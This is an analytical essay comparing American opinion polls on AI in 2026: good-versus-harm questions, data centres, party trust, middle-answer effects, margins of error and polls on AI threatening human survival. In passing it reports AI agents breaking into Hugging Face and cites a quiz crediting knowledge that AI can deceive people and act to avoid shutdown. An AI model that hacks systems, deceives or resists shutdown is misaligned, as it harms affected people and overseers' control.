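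The question about the average American helps separate optimism about oneself from other explanations. About 14 points of the 24-point gap in risk lie between society and the average American, and that part needn't be a bias. Convincing fake videos could damage elections without doing much to any one voter, and someone who expects this should rate the risk to society higher than the risk to individuals.

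The remaining gap of about 11 points is between respondents' answers about the average American and about themselves. This looks more like the optimism of Weinstein's students, since a representative group of people can't all be safer than average. But most of them can be if the harm falls heavily on a minority, and someone with a secure job may know that other people's jobs are less secure. People also know their own lives from experience but the rest of the country largely from the news, where layoffs get more attention than time saved by a chatbot.

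People don't always rate AI more favorably for themselves than for society. In the Fox News survey, 37% called AI good for their mental health, the same share that called it good for society. Among voters with jobs, 51% called it good for their current job and 39% bad. People's answers about themselves evidently depend on which part of their lives they have in mind.

### Risks and benefits

The October survey also asked people to rate the risk of harmful consequences from AI's growth and the chance of welcome ones.

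| Possible consequence | "High risk", % | "Big chance", % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73 | |
| Many jobs disappear | 65 | |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62 | |
| Economic inequality grows | 54 | |
| Everyday tasks become easier | | 34 |
| The United States dominates AI technology | | 30 |
| People become more productive | | 20 |
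| AI creates many new jobs | | 13 |

Fewer people, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction. ABC News points out that about the same share saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

Those two shares are not really comparable. "Chance" refers only to how likely something is, but people often use "risk" for a mixture of how likely it is and how bad it would be. Most people would call a one-in-ten possibility of extinction a high risk but not a big chance. The wording therefore probably makes harms look more expected than benefits, especially severe harms. A split-ballot experiment could measure the effect by asking half the sample about the "chance" of every item.

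The survey asked about both job losses and job gains, which allows a partial check on whether the words "risk" and "chance" produced the pessimism. While 65% saw a high risk of many lost jobs, 13% saw a big chance of many new ones. Pew's question on jobs uses neither word, and its answers in June were even more lopsided, so the pessimism about jobs, at least, isn't a product of those words.

The choice of items also matters. Some of the harms are already familiar, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. None of the four benefits concerns medicine, where Annenberg found Americans most hopeful. If the list had included new treatments, its top item would very likely have been more popular.

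People who didn't answer "big chance" may still expect some benefit. On productivity, 38% saw little or no chance of a gain, which leaves about 42% somewhere in between. More people were doubtful about jobs, with 52% seeing little or no chance that AI would create many new ones. Still, it is odd that so few expect a productivity gain from tools that a third of workers were already using at work, according to Quinnipiac's March poll. Some respondents may have been thinking of people in general becoming lazier, which would fit the 62% who worry about decision-making.

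At least 15% of adults see a high risk that many jobs will disappear and still call AI good for themselves.

### Data centres, in the country and nearby

In the survey, 66% of respondents opposed building new data centres in the United States and 30% supported it. Opposition rose to 72% for a new data centre in the respondent's own community. Answers on whether AI is good or bad showed the opposite pattern, with respondents less negative about its effect on themselves than on society.

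The difference is only 6 points, though, so few opponents just want the data centres built somewhere else. If nearly everyone who opposes data centres nationally also opposes one nearby, which seems likely, then about nine in ten local opponents don't want new ones anywhere. Water use and traffic mostly affect the neighbours, so they can't fully explain this wider opposition. Environmental worries may be part of the reason. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covers a September poll by AP-NORC and EPIC in which Americans were more concerned about AI's effects on the environment than a year earlier.

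Opposition to a local data centre was 78% in rural communities, 72% in suburbs and 69% in cities, where companies are much less likely to build one. The overall figure matches Quinnipiac's 72% from September and is well above the 61% in Annenberg's summer survey, which offered a middle answer.

Polls differ on whether regular AI users accept data centres. Annenberg found 60% of heavy users opposed to data centres in their area. But in a survey of voters described in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 54% of those who use AI at least weekly were in favour, although 67% of all voters were opposed. The middle answer Annenberg offered can't explain the difference, because it would have lowered opposition among heavy users.

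### Trust in neither party

Interviews began ten days after President Trump announced the agreement on voluntary safety measures. Two thirds of adults said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount. Two thirds also disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. ABC News reports no question about the agreement, so these answers don't show what people thought of it, but most adults clearly still wanted more regulation after it was announced.

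The survey asked half the sample which party they trust to do a better job on AI. Forty-nine percent chose neither, 26% the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 6% both equally, according to Ipsos (2026). The share choosing neither was higher on AI than on any of the twelve other issues the survey asked about, including the economy, crime and healthcare. Corruption in government came closest, at 41%. Each party also had its lowest share on AI.

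Only 1% skipped the question, so the people who chose "neither" probably include some who had no idea what the parties propose on AI, as well as those who distrust both. Many voters may not yet associate AI with a party the way they do healthcare or immigration.

The Democrats' 7-point advantage is larger than chance would explain. It is also new, since ABC News reports that the parties were roughly level in April. A Fox News (2026) poll that month also found them close, with 51% of voters saying the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% saying the Republicans would. Those answers add up to 97%, so the poll apparently didn't offer "neither", which about half of Americans chose when ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos offered it.

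## Why the five surveys give such different shares

Across the five surveys Roser compared, the negative share ranges from 39% to 57% and the positive share from 9% to 42%. The last column of the table leaves out people who chose a middle answer or gave no opinion, and shows how many of the rest were negative.

| Pollster | Negative, % | Middle answer, % | Positive, % | Not sure or no answer, % | Lead of negative | Negative among those who took a side, % |
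| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | 52 | 37 | 9 | 2 | 43 | 85 |
| Gallup | 39 | 52 | 9 | 0 | 30 | 81 |
| Annenberg | 39 | 35 | 18 | 8 | 21 | 68 |
| Quinnipiac | 55 | not offered | 34 | 11 | 21 | 62 |
| Ipsos | 57 | not offered | 42 | 1 | 15 | 58 |

The most likely explanation is that some surveys offered a middle answer and others didn't. The three pollsters who offered one found at most 18% positive, and the two who didn't found at least 34%. The negative share follows this pattern less closely, since Pew, which offered a middle answer, found almost as large a negative share as Quinnipiac, which didn't.

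### Where the people in the middle would go

If Gallup had used Ipsos's forced choice and got Ipsos's result, its negative share would have risen from 39% to 57% and its positive share from 9% to 42%. About 18 points of the 52% who chose "equal amounts" would have gone to the negative side and 33 to the positive side. People in the middle would therefore lean towards good by almost two to one, while those who took a side in Gallup's survey were negative by more than four to one.

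This calculation illustrates the effect of the middle answer but doesn't measure it. The two surveys also differed in their questions, dates and panels, and the calculation attributes the effects of those differences to the middle answer too.

The table repeats the calculation for each survey that had a middle answer, counting people who were unsure as part of the middle.

| Survey | To match Quinnipiac: points to negative / positive | To match Ipsos: points to negative / positive |
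| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | 3 / 25 | 5 / 33 |
| Gallup | 16 / 25 | 18 / 33 |
| Annenberg | 16 / 16 | 18 / 24 |

The row for Pew shows how misleading this can be. The calculation implies that seven in eight of the people who are equally concerned and excited would call AI good for society, which seems implausible. Some of those who told Pew they were more concerned than excited would probably call it good too.

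In every cell, the positive side gains at least as many points as the negative side. But all six comparisons use the same two forced-choice surveys, so they aren't independent evidence. If something else about those surveys made people more positive, it would affect every row.

### Experiments with middle answers

Researchers can test the effect of a middle answer with a split-ballot experiment, offering it to only a random half of the sample. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1980 and 1981. According to *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014), Schuman and Presser asked, for example, whether marijuana laws should be stricter or less strict, with or without the option "the same as now". They also asked whether US foreign aid was too much or too little, with or without "the right amount". Interviewers recorded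 the middle answer if people volunteered it, even when the question left it out.

More people chose the middle answer when it was offered, but Schuman and Presser found little sign that this changed the balance between the two sides. The middle answer seemed to draw from each side in proportion to that side's size. Ayidiya and McClendon got similar results by mail in 1990.

Other researchers did find some change in the balance. Kalton, Roberts and Holt reported six split-ballot tests in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (1980), and George Bishop published more experiments in 1987. Sturgis and colleagues write that the effects in these studies were not substantial and did not all go in the same direction.

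If Schuman and Presser's result held for AI and nothing else differed between the surveys, the numbers in the last column of the first table would all be about the same. Without its middle answer, Gallup's question would give about 81% negative and 19% positive. Neither forced-choice survey came close to that. So AI is an unusual subject, other differences between the surveys matter a great deal, or both.

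AI may well be unusual, because so many people have mixed feelings about it. Someone can favour "the same as now" as a policy for its own sake, but "equal amounts of harm and good" appeals to people who see both. In March, 80% of adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI and 35% that they were excited. However many people gave both answers, they make up more than twice as large a fraction of the excited as of the concerned, because fewer people are excited. A middle answer for people with mixed feelings should therefore draw a larger fraction of the positive side than of the negative one.

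The effect would have to be very uneven to explain the whole difference between Gallup and Ipsos, though. In Ipsos's survey, the milder answers made up 40 percentage points on each side. If only the people who gave those answers moved to the middle, 33 of the 40 points on the good side would have to move to produce Gallup's result, but only about 18 on the bad side.

Another possibility is that people in the middle split about evenly when they have to choose. Both sides then grow by the same number of points, and the lead stays the same. This fits Annenberg and Quinnipiac, which both have a lead of 21 points although Annenberg's two shares are much smaller. It can't explain why the lead is 30 points in Gallup's survey and 43 in Pew's.

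If many people in the middle guess when they have to pick a side, one would expect an even split. O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic give some support to this idea in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*. They analysed a 1992 experiment in the Euro-Barometer survey on attitudes to science and technology, and found that offering a middle answer reduced random error without making the answers a less valid measure of people's attitudes. If the same is true of questions about AI, a forced choice produces more random answers, which move each side's share closer to 50%.

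The number of answers on each side may also matter. Pew and Gallup offered only one positive answer, while Annenberg offered "somewhat positive" and "very positive". Annenberg's positive share was 18%, and 10 points of that came from "somewhat positive". Some of those people might have chosen the middle if the only positive answer had been "more good than harm". Sturgis and colleagues also cite work by Duane Alwin, who found three-answer scales less reliable than two-answer ones and attributed this to the ambiguity of the middle answer. Five-answer scales like Annenberg's were about as reliable as four-answer ones.

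### People with no opinion

Sturgis and colleagues argue that split-ballot experiments can't show why people choose the middle, so they asked people directly. In spring 2008, interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one question, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Anyone who chose a "neither/nor" answer, such as "neither agree nor disagree", then had to say whether they had an opinion in the middle or no opinion. Depending on the subject, 69% to 84% of them said they had no opinion, and 13% to 26% said they were in the middle.

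The figure for AI is probably much lower, because the researchers deliberately chose obscure subjects on which many people would have no opinion, and they expect fewer such cases on familiar subjects. The answer options are also worded differently. Someone who has never thought about nanotechnology can truthfully say that they neither agree nor disagree with a statement about it, but someone who answers "equal amounts of harm and good" is making a claim about AI.

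The researchers also found that, among people with no opinion, those who said they were interested in politics or science were more likely to choose the middle than to admit they didn't know. The researchers think they were embarrassed to admit it. If the same happens with AI, the many self-described experts who chose "equal amounts" in Gallup's 2024 survey are weaker evidence of considered views than they seem. Embarrassment is probably a smaller problem in a web survey, because no interviewer is listening.

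The researchers also asked two of the questions again with a new sample of 2,084 people and offered a random half of them "don't know" as an answer. The share choosing the middle did not fall. So adding "not sure" to Gallup's question might identify few of the people who have no opinion. A follow-up question to everyone who says "equal amounts" would be a better test.

### Feelings and judgements

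Pew is the only one of the five pollsters whose question in Roser's chart is about feelings. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act. In the database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI that they analysed, the vast majority of the public opinion questions concern what people think, which makes Pew's best-known question on AI unusual.

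Pew and Quinnipiac have each asked people both how they feel about AI and how they judge its effects, and for both pollsters the negative lead was about twice as large on feelings as on judgements. Pew's was 43 points on feelings and 24 on AI's impact on society. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% were concerned and 35% were excited, a gap of 45 points. (People who were both count once on each side and cancel out, so this gap is comparable to Pew's lead.) In the same poll, "more harm" led "more good" by 21 points.

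If Roser had used Pew's question about society instead, the leads in his chart would range from 15 to 30 points rather than from 15 to 43. Pew's negative share among people who took a side would fall from 85% to 71%, close to Annenberg's 68%. The difference between asking about feelings and asking for judgements may therefore account for about half the spread in the leads.

### Now or later, good or harmful

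Gallup and Ipsos asked what AI is or does now, while Quinnipiac and Annenberg asked for a forecast. This difference seems to matter less than the others, or at least has no consistent effect. Among the surveys that offered a middle answer, negative answers led positive ones by more in Gallup's question about the present than in Annenberg's about the next ten years. Among those that forced a choice, the negative lead was larger for Quinnipiac's forecast (21 points) than for Ipsos's question about the present (15 points).

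Whether pollsters ask about society or about people themselves has a clearer effect. In both Pew's and Ipsos's surveys, the negative lead was 16 points smaller on the personal question than on the one about society. Quinnipiac's question is the only one in the chart about people's own lives, yet its 21-point lead for "more harm" was not the smallest of the five. When Ipsos asked about people personally, 50% said AI is good for them and 49% said it is bad, ABC News reports.

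The two leads are about 22 points apart, and chance would explain at most 8 or so of those points. Timing doesn't explain the difference either, because Quinnipiac found a lead of 19 points in late September, less than two weeks before Ipsos began its survey.

People might take "day-to-day lives" to include what others do with AI, such as sending fake videos, and "for you personally" to mean the tools they use themselves. A Fox News survey of voters counts against this explanation. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that 50% of them called AI good in day-to-day life. This is the same share as on Ipsos's personal question and far above Quinnipiac's 34%, although Fox News and Quinnipiac asked about nearly the same subject.

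The word "harm" could be part of the explanation. Someone who finds a chatbot handy can call AI good without thinking much about its drawbacks, but "more good than harm" draws attention to them. Gallup also used the word, and its lead was 9 points larger than Annenberg's. Both comparisons fit this explanation but are far from proof, since the questions differed in other ways. Quinnipiac, for instance, had asked people earlier in the interview how concerned they were about AI. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about "harm" and the other half whether AI is "bad".

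### Phone and web

Quinnipiac polled by phone, which probably affected how many people gave no opinion. Its respondents could say "I don't know", and 11% did not take a side. Ipsos's respondents, who answered on the web, would have had to skip the question, and about 1% did.

People who hear the possible answers rather than read them may also favour the last one. Quinnipiac's question listed "more harm than good" last, so this could have slightly raised the negative share if the interviewers always read the answers in that order. But there is no sign of a large effect, because the negative answer led by the same margin in Annenberg's online survey.

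Pew used both phone and web in June, but its results can't show whether the survey mode affects people's answers. The 126 people it interviewed by phone were not a random part of the panel, and the margin of error for so few people is at least 9 points. Pew also modifies its questions slightly for the phone (Pew Research Center, 2026). ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos had a similar problem when they moved their polls online, because they reformatted their questions for the web in January 2024. A proper test would assign panel members at random to phone or web and keep the wording as similar as possible.

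### The label "AI"

All five pollsters called the technology "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so the label can't explain why their results differ. It could, however, have made all five sets of results more negative or more positive than another name would have.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested such labels in two experiments with people recruited through Prolific, mostly in Britain. In the first, 397 people each answered questions about one of ten terms. People saw "artificial intelligence" as less familiar, harder for humans to control and more like a person than a "computer program". But the label made no significant difference to how well people thought the technology would do thirteen tasks compared with a human, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

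In the second experiment, 622 people read about a system that either assigned a worker called Chris maintenance work in a factory or judged his performance in a call centre from recordings. Some people read that the system was "artificial intelligence", and others read "algorithm", "computer program" or another term, but the description was otherwise the same. People rated an "algorithm" as fairer than "artificial intelligence" and trusted it more. They rated a "sophisticated statistical model" most favourably when it judged Chris's performance but least favourably when it assigned his work.

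The terms "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" did not produce clearly different results on fairness or trust. This is consistent with the small changes in Pew's results after it stopped asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2022, although Pew's old wording used the two terms together rather than one in place of the other.

The experiments suggest that Americans might be somewhat less negative if pollsters asked about "algorithms". That isn't obviously a better question, because companies, politicians and newspapers say "AI", and part of what people dislike may be what they associate with that name. Langer and colleagues also gave participants very little information besides the label. Americans in 2026 have heard a good deal about AI, so a different name might affect them less.

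### The margin of error of a lead

Doubling a survey's published margin of error gives only a rough margin for the lead. If a share *p*₁ is negative and a share *p*₂ is positive, a more precise margin is

1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*)

Here *n* is the effective sample size, the number of interviews divided by the design effect. The formula accounts for the link between the two shares, since a sample that happens to include too many negative people will usually include too few positive ones.

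For Ipsos, the shares are 0.57 and 0.42. Its published margin of error of 2 points implies an effective sample of about 2,400, so the margin of error for the lead is 1.96 × √((0.99 − 0.0225) / 2,400), or about 4 points. The table gives the results for all five surveys. The Gallup result assumes the same effective sample as in 2025, when Gallup reported a margin of 2.8 points.

| Pollster | Effective sample | Lead | Margin of error of the lead |
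| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | 2,960 | 43 | 2.3 |
| Gallup | 1,225 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Annenberg | 790 | 21 | 5.1 |
| Quinnipiac | 880 | 21 | 6.1 |
| Ipsos | 2,400 | 15 | 3.9 |

Every lead is more than three times its margin of error, so sampling chance can't have produced any of them. The margin of error is smaller when more respondents give middle answers. Quinnipiac has a slightly larger effective sample than Annenberg but a wider margin of error, because more of its respondents took a side.

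The margin of error for the difference between two leads is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The lead in Quinnipiac's survey is 6 points larger than in Ipsos's, and the margin for that difference is about 7, so the difference could be chance. The same is true of Annenberg and Ipsos. Although their positive shares are 18%, 34% and 42%, these three surveys are consistent with a single underlying lead of somewhat under 20 points. Gallup's and Pew's leads are too large to be consistent with the same figure.

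### What agreement in direction establishes

Offering a middle answer changes the shares a great deal, but it is very unlikely to be why the negative side leads. In Pew's survey it can't be, because a majority, 52%, chose the negative answer. To produce a tie, the positive side would need 41 of the 52 points in the middle in Gallup's survey (about four in five) and 32 of the 43 points in the middle or unsure in Annenberg's (about three in four). To match Ipsos's result, it would need only about two in three of those points in Gallup's survey and fewer than three in five in Annenberg's.

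The other explanations can't account for the lead of negative answers, because each relies on a feature missing from at least one survey where negative answers still led. Three pollsters didn't use the word "harm", three didn't ask for a forecast, and four hardly used the phone. The strength of Roser's method is that it can rule out these explanations even though nobody can say exactly how much each difference matters.

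Comparing the five surveys can't show the effect of anything they all have in common. All the pollsters used the label "AI", asked about it in general rather than about a particular use, and depended on people who are willing to answer surveys. These shared features could have affected the results even where the surveys agree. The tie on Ipsos's personal question shows how much the subject of a question can matter.

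The agreement also doesn't show how many Americans are negative about AI. In *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain why it is so hard to identify one survey that got the number right. Researchers can in principle check someone's answer to a factual question, such as how many rooms their home has, but there is no outside record to check an opinion against. Even a split-ballot experiment usually shows only how sensitive people's answers are to the wording, not which wording is best.

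So 39% and 57% can both be accurate, as answers to different questions. The same is true of 9% and 42%, but the choice between those two affects a reader's impression far more. Roser uses the 9% to show that few Americans are enthusiastic about AI, and Ipsos's 2% for "extremely good" supports him. But many people approve of something without being enthusiastic about it, so taking 9% as the share of Americans who think AI is good for society leaves out about a third of adults, who called it good when Ipsos made them choose.

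## How many Americans think AI could threaten human survival

Roser's article also cites a poll that is not one of its five surveys. Between 24 and 27 September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,202 adults by phone: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser adds up the first two groups and writes that this majority of 73% "believe there is a risk" of AI endangering humanity's survival.

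This paraphrase is fair if taken literally, because it makes little sense to be concerned about something one thinks is impossible. The share who see some risk may be higher than 73%, since a person who sees a tiny or very distant risk can honestly answer "not so concerned".

But Quinnipiac didn't ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, and many readers will take the sentence to mean that 73% consider one fairly likely. Concern depends on how bad something would be as well as how likely it is. Most people who worry about a house fire don't expect to have one. Human extinction would be so much worse that a 1% chance is reason enough to be very concerned.

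The question's wording also makes it easy to agree. It covers any future AI system, has no time limit, and adds a redundant "potentially" after "could". "Threaten" is also weaker than "end", since nuclear weapons have threatened human survival for decades without ending it.

Quinnipiac asked directly about human survival, but few people bring it up unprompted. In 2025, Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, and 17% of them mentioned losing control over AI. That is about 10% of all adults, and some of them may not have been thinking of extinction.

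### From 27% to 73%

Other pollsters have asked about the same danger in different words. ABC News reports that 33% of people in its October survey with The Washington Post and Ipsos rated the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI as high. YouGov's *AI* (2026) gives results for a question about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The London company Public First, polling for the news outlet Politico, asked how great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in total. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that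 AI would drive humanity extinct.

| Pollster or client | Dates, 2026 | Sample | Answers counted | Share, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, probability sample | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73 |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online, probably opt-in | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63 |
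| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 citizens, opt-in panel | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45 |
| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, probability sample | High risk of human extinction | 33 |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27 |

The 73% and the 33% both come from probability samples, so the use of opt-in panels can't explain this range. Pollsters collected the two samples about two weeks apart.

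Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked how concerned people are, but their results differ by 28 points. Part of the gap comes from YouGov's "not sure" answer, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 74% were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and 54% in YouGov's. YouGov's phrase "will cause the end" describes a more definite and complete disaster than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten". YouGov also asked how concerned people were "if at all", which makes it easier to admit to no concern. Wording may not account for all of the remaining gap of about 20 points, because the interviews were almost six months apart and one poll was conducted by phone and the other online.

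Asking about a "high risk" lowers the figure because it excludes everyone who sees a small or moderate risk. On Public First's graded list, the top two answers, "almost certain" and "significant", add up to 37%, close to the 33% who told Ipsos the risk was high. A majority of Americans see a risk of destruction only if one counts the 26% who called it moderate. Counting them is reasonable, but a headline with the total hides the difference between them and the people who are almost certain.

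The 17% who chose "almost certain" are the hardest to take at face value. The question had no deadline, so some may have meant that humanity can't last forever and that AI is as likely a cause of its end as any. Others may not have read the question properly. If 10% of respondents had clicked "almost certain" without thinking, only about 8% of the rest would have had to mean it for the total to reach 17%.

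Public First asked people to rate a risk, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the result as fear. Roser did the reverse, treating concern as a belief about risk. Neither step is outrageous, but people can see a moderate risk without feeling much fear, and they can fear something they think probably won't happen.

A single belief can produce all of these answers. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI poses an existential threat to humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would have good reason to tell Quinnipiac they are very concerned. They would probably choose "moderate" or "significant" from Public First's list, and might well call the risk high if Ipsos asked. But they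 would have to tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, so they would count towards the 73% but not the 27%.

### Asking for a number

A pollster could avoid much of this by asking for a probability. The closest example is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, people rated how likely several outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 100. About half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

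This is not a probability of extinction, because "significant harm" could mean mass unemployment. It is also conditional on a lack of safeguards, so someone who thinks such harm is 90% likely without them, but expects governments to insist on them, may see little overall risk. The company reached people by text message and through an online panel. It says it selected everyone at random, but a random draw from a panel is a probability sample only if the panel itself was recruited at random.

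In the same survey, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks. This does not show that they expect extinction, since a person who thinks the chance is 1% could agree. Respondents had just read a description in which critics warned of "extreme risks" and supporters promised "enormous benefits".

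Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop the technology. Some presumably thought it too far-fetched to count. Others may have overlooked the word "not", since between 22% and 24% gave the same answer for each of the other five risks on the list.

People who scored higher on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can already do took the danger more seriously. Among high scorers, 79% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the fear doesn't come from ignorance, because the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. People who already saw AI as dangerous would have found those answers easier to guess, so the link is partly a result of how the test was scored.

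### Extinction compared with other worries

More Americans worry about other harms from AI than about extinction. In spring 2026, YouGov asked respondents to rate their concern about the end of the human race and fifteen other possible results of AI on the same scale. Forty-five percent were very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Among the other fifteen, concern was lowest for AI reinforcing biases in society, at 65%, and highest for misleading fake video and audio and the loss of privacy, at 81% each. Eighteen percent were very concerned about extinction, compared with 37% to 63% for the other harms.

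When a pollster names a harm and asks how concerned people are about it, two thirds or more often say they are concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% for human survival fits this pattern and is close to the figures for harmful weapons (72%) and mental health problems (72%). It is notable that concern about human survival is about as common as concern about these more ordinary harms.

When YouGov asked in 2023 about possible causes of the end of humanity, at least four worried more people than AI did.

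Naming AI in the question hardly seems to raise the share of people who are concerned. In February 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned (*Technology and Its Effects*, 2026). When it asked about AI a month later, the figure was 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people may already think of AI when they hear "a technology". Others may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, or may be gloomy about humanity's future in general. If so, some of the concern that pollsters record about AI and extinction would exist without AI.

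In The Argument's poll, Jain found that nearly all voters who thought AI would probably end humanity left it out of their top two political issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out, while about 2% thought extinction likely and included it. So roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two. Among all voters the share was 6%, so people who thought extinction likely were hardly any more likely to choose AI.

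Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is too strong. A voter can have only two top issues, and someone struggling with rent may put the cost of living first without being indifferent to extinction. Voters may also think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician can do much about it. Still, the result suggests that many people hold this belief weakly, or at least don't act on it as they would on a danger they expected soon.

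### People using AI, or AI acting alone

Concern about human survival can include fear of people misusing AI as well as fear of AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

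At least 40% of adults were therefore concerned about human survival but did not name autonomous agents as the greater danger. Some of them may think even obedient AI could be very dangerous, because a government or a terrorist group could use it to make a weapon.

However, the 33% is not the share who fear autonomous AI, since people had to choose and many presumably fear both. CBS News found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That question includes harms much smaller than extinction, such as an AI system crashing a hospital's computers. CBS News (2026) ran its May poll on AI with YouGov, so the September sample probably came from an opt-in panel too.

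### Did the warnings of September raise concern?

September 2026 was an unusual time to ask Americans about human survival because Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for slower development of advanced AI, and the July break-in at Hugging Face was still recent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

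About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe what they say, according to The Express Tribune, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products look powerful. Ipsos ran its October survey for ABC News and The Washington Post after President Trump had called such warnings a "hoax", so people had already heard both sides.

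Quinnipiac published no earlier result for its survival question, so its 73% doesn't show whether concern rose. YouGov's question is more useful for tracking change because the company has repeated it since 2023. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but this matters less for measuring a trend than for estimating how many people are concerned at one time.

| YouGov survey | People | Very or somewhat concerned, % |
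| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45 |

Concern fell by about 10 points after the first wave of publicity about ChatGPT and then recovered. The low point comes from the 2024 survey, as reported by MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose again after March 2025. The 9-point increase between the last two surveys in the table is larger than chance would explain.

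Between November 2023 and spring 2026, the share of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival rose by only 2 points, but the share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% to 38%. The share who were unsure rose from 11% in YouGov (2023) to 18%.

Concern appears to have risen further by September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts it at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, almost unchanged from 45%. If about three in ten adults are liberals, and everyone else was at least as worried as conservatives, then about half of all adults or more were concerned. That would be at least 4 points above the spring figure, a small rise for a month full of warnings, and it could partly be chance.

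The other polls show a similar divide. In October, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, ABC News reports. In Public First's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

More general opinions of AI changed little around the same time. Reuters reports that the share of Americans who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but the rise could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was slightly lower in September than in March. The warnings may have made people more worried about extinction in particular, but more than a quarter of the voters The Argument polled in early June already thought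 extinction was likely.

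## How party and age divide opinion, and whether it is getting worse

Roser writes that concern about AI "is not confined to one party", citing Pew's June 2026 survey, in which 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Only about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned. The other surveys also find many worried Republicans, but most of them show a wider gap between the parties than Pew does, and in one of them Republicans were not negative on balance.

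A group that makes up a quarter of the respondents has about twice the margin of error of the whole sample, and the margin for the difference between two such groups is even larger. For parties of that size, a difference of less than about 9 points in Quinnipiac's March poll, or 6 points in Ipsos's October survey, could be due to chance. Pew interviewed more people and counts independents with the party they lean towards, so the threshold for its survey is 4 points.

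### Republicans and Democrats

The table shows the percentage of each group that chose the answer shown. The Ipsos results come from ABC News and the others from Pew and the Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Answer, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 56 | counted with a party | 49 |
| AI is bad for society (Ipsos) | 63 | 58 | 47 |
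| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 59 | 58 | 52 |
| Very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac) | 89 | 80 | 78 |
| Very concerned (Quinnipiac) | 49 | 42 | 28 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 78 | 73 | 61 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality (Ipsos) | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 88 | 80 | 59 |

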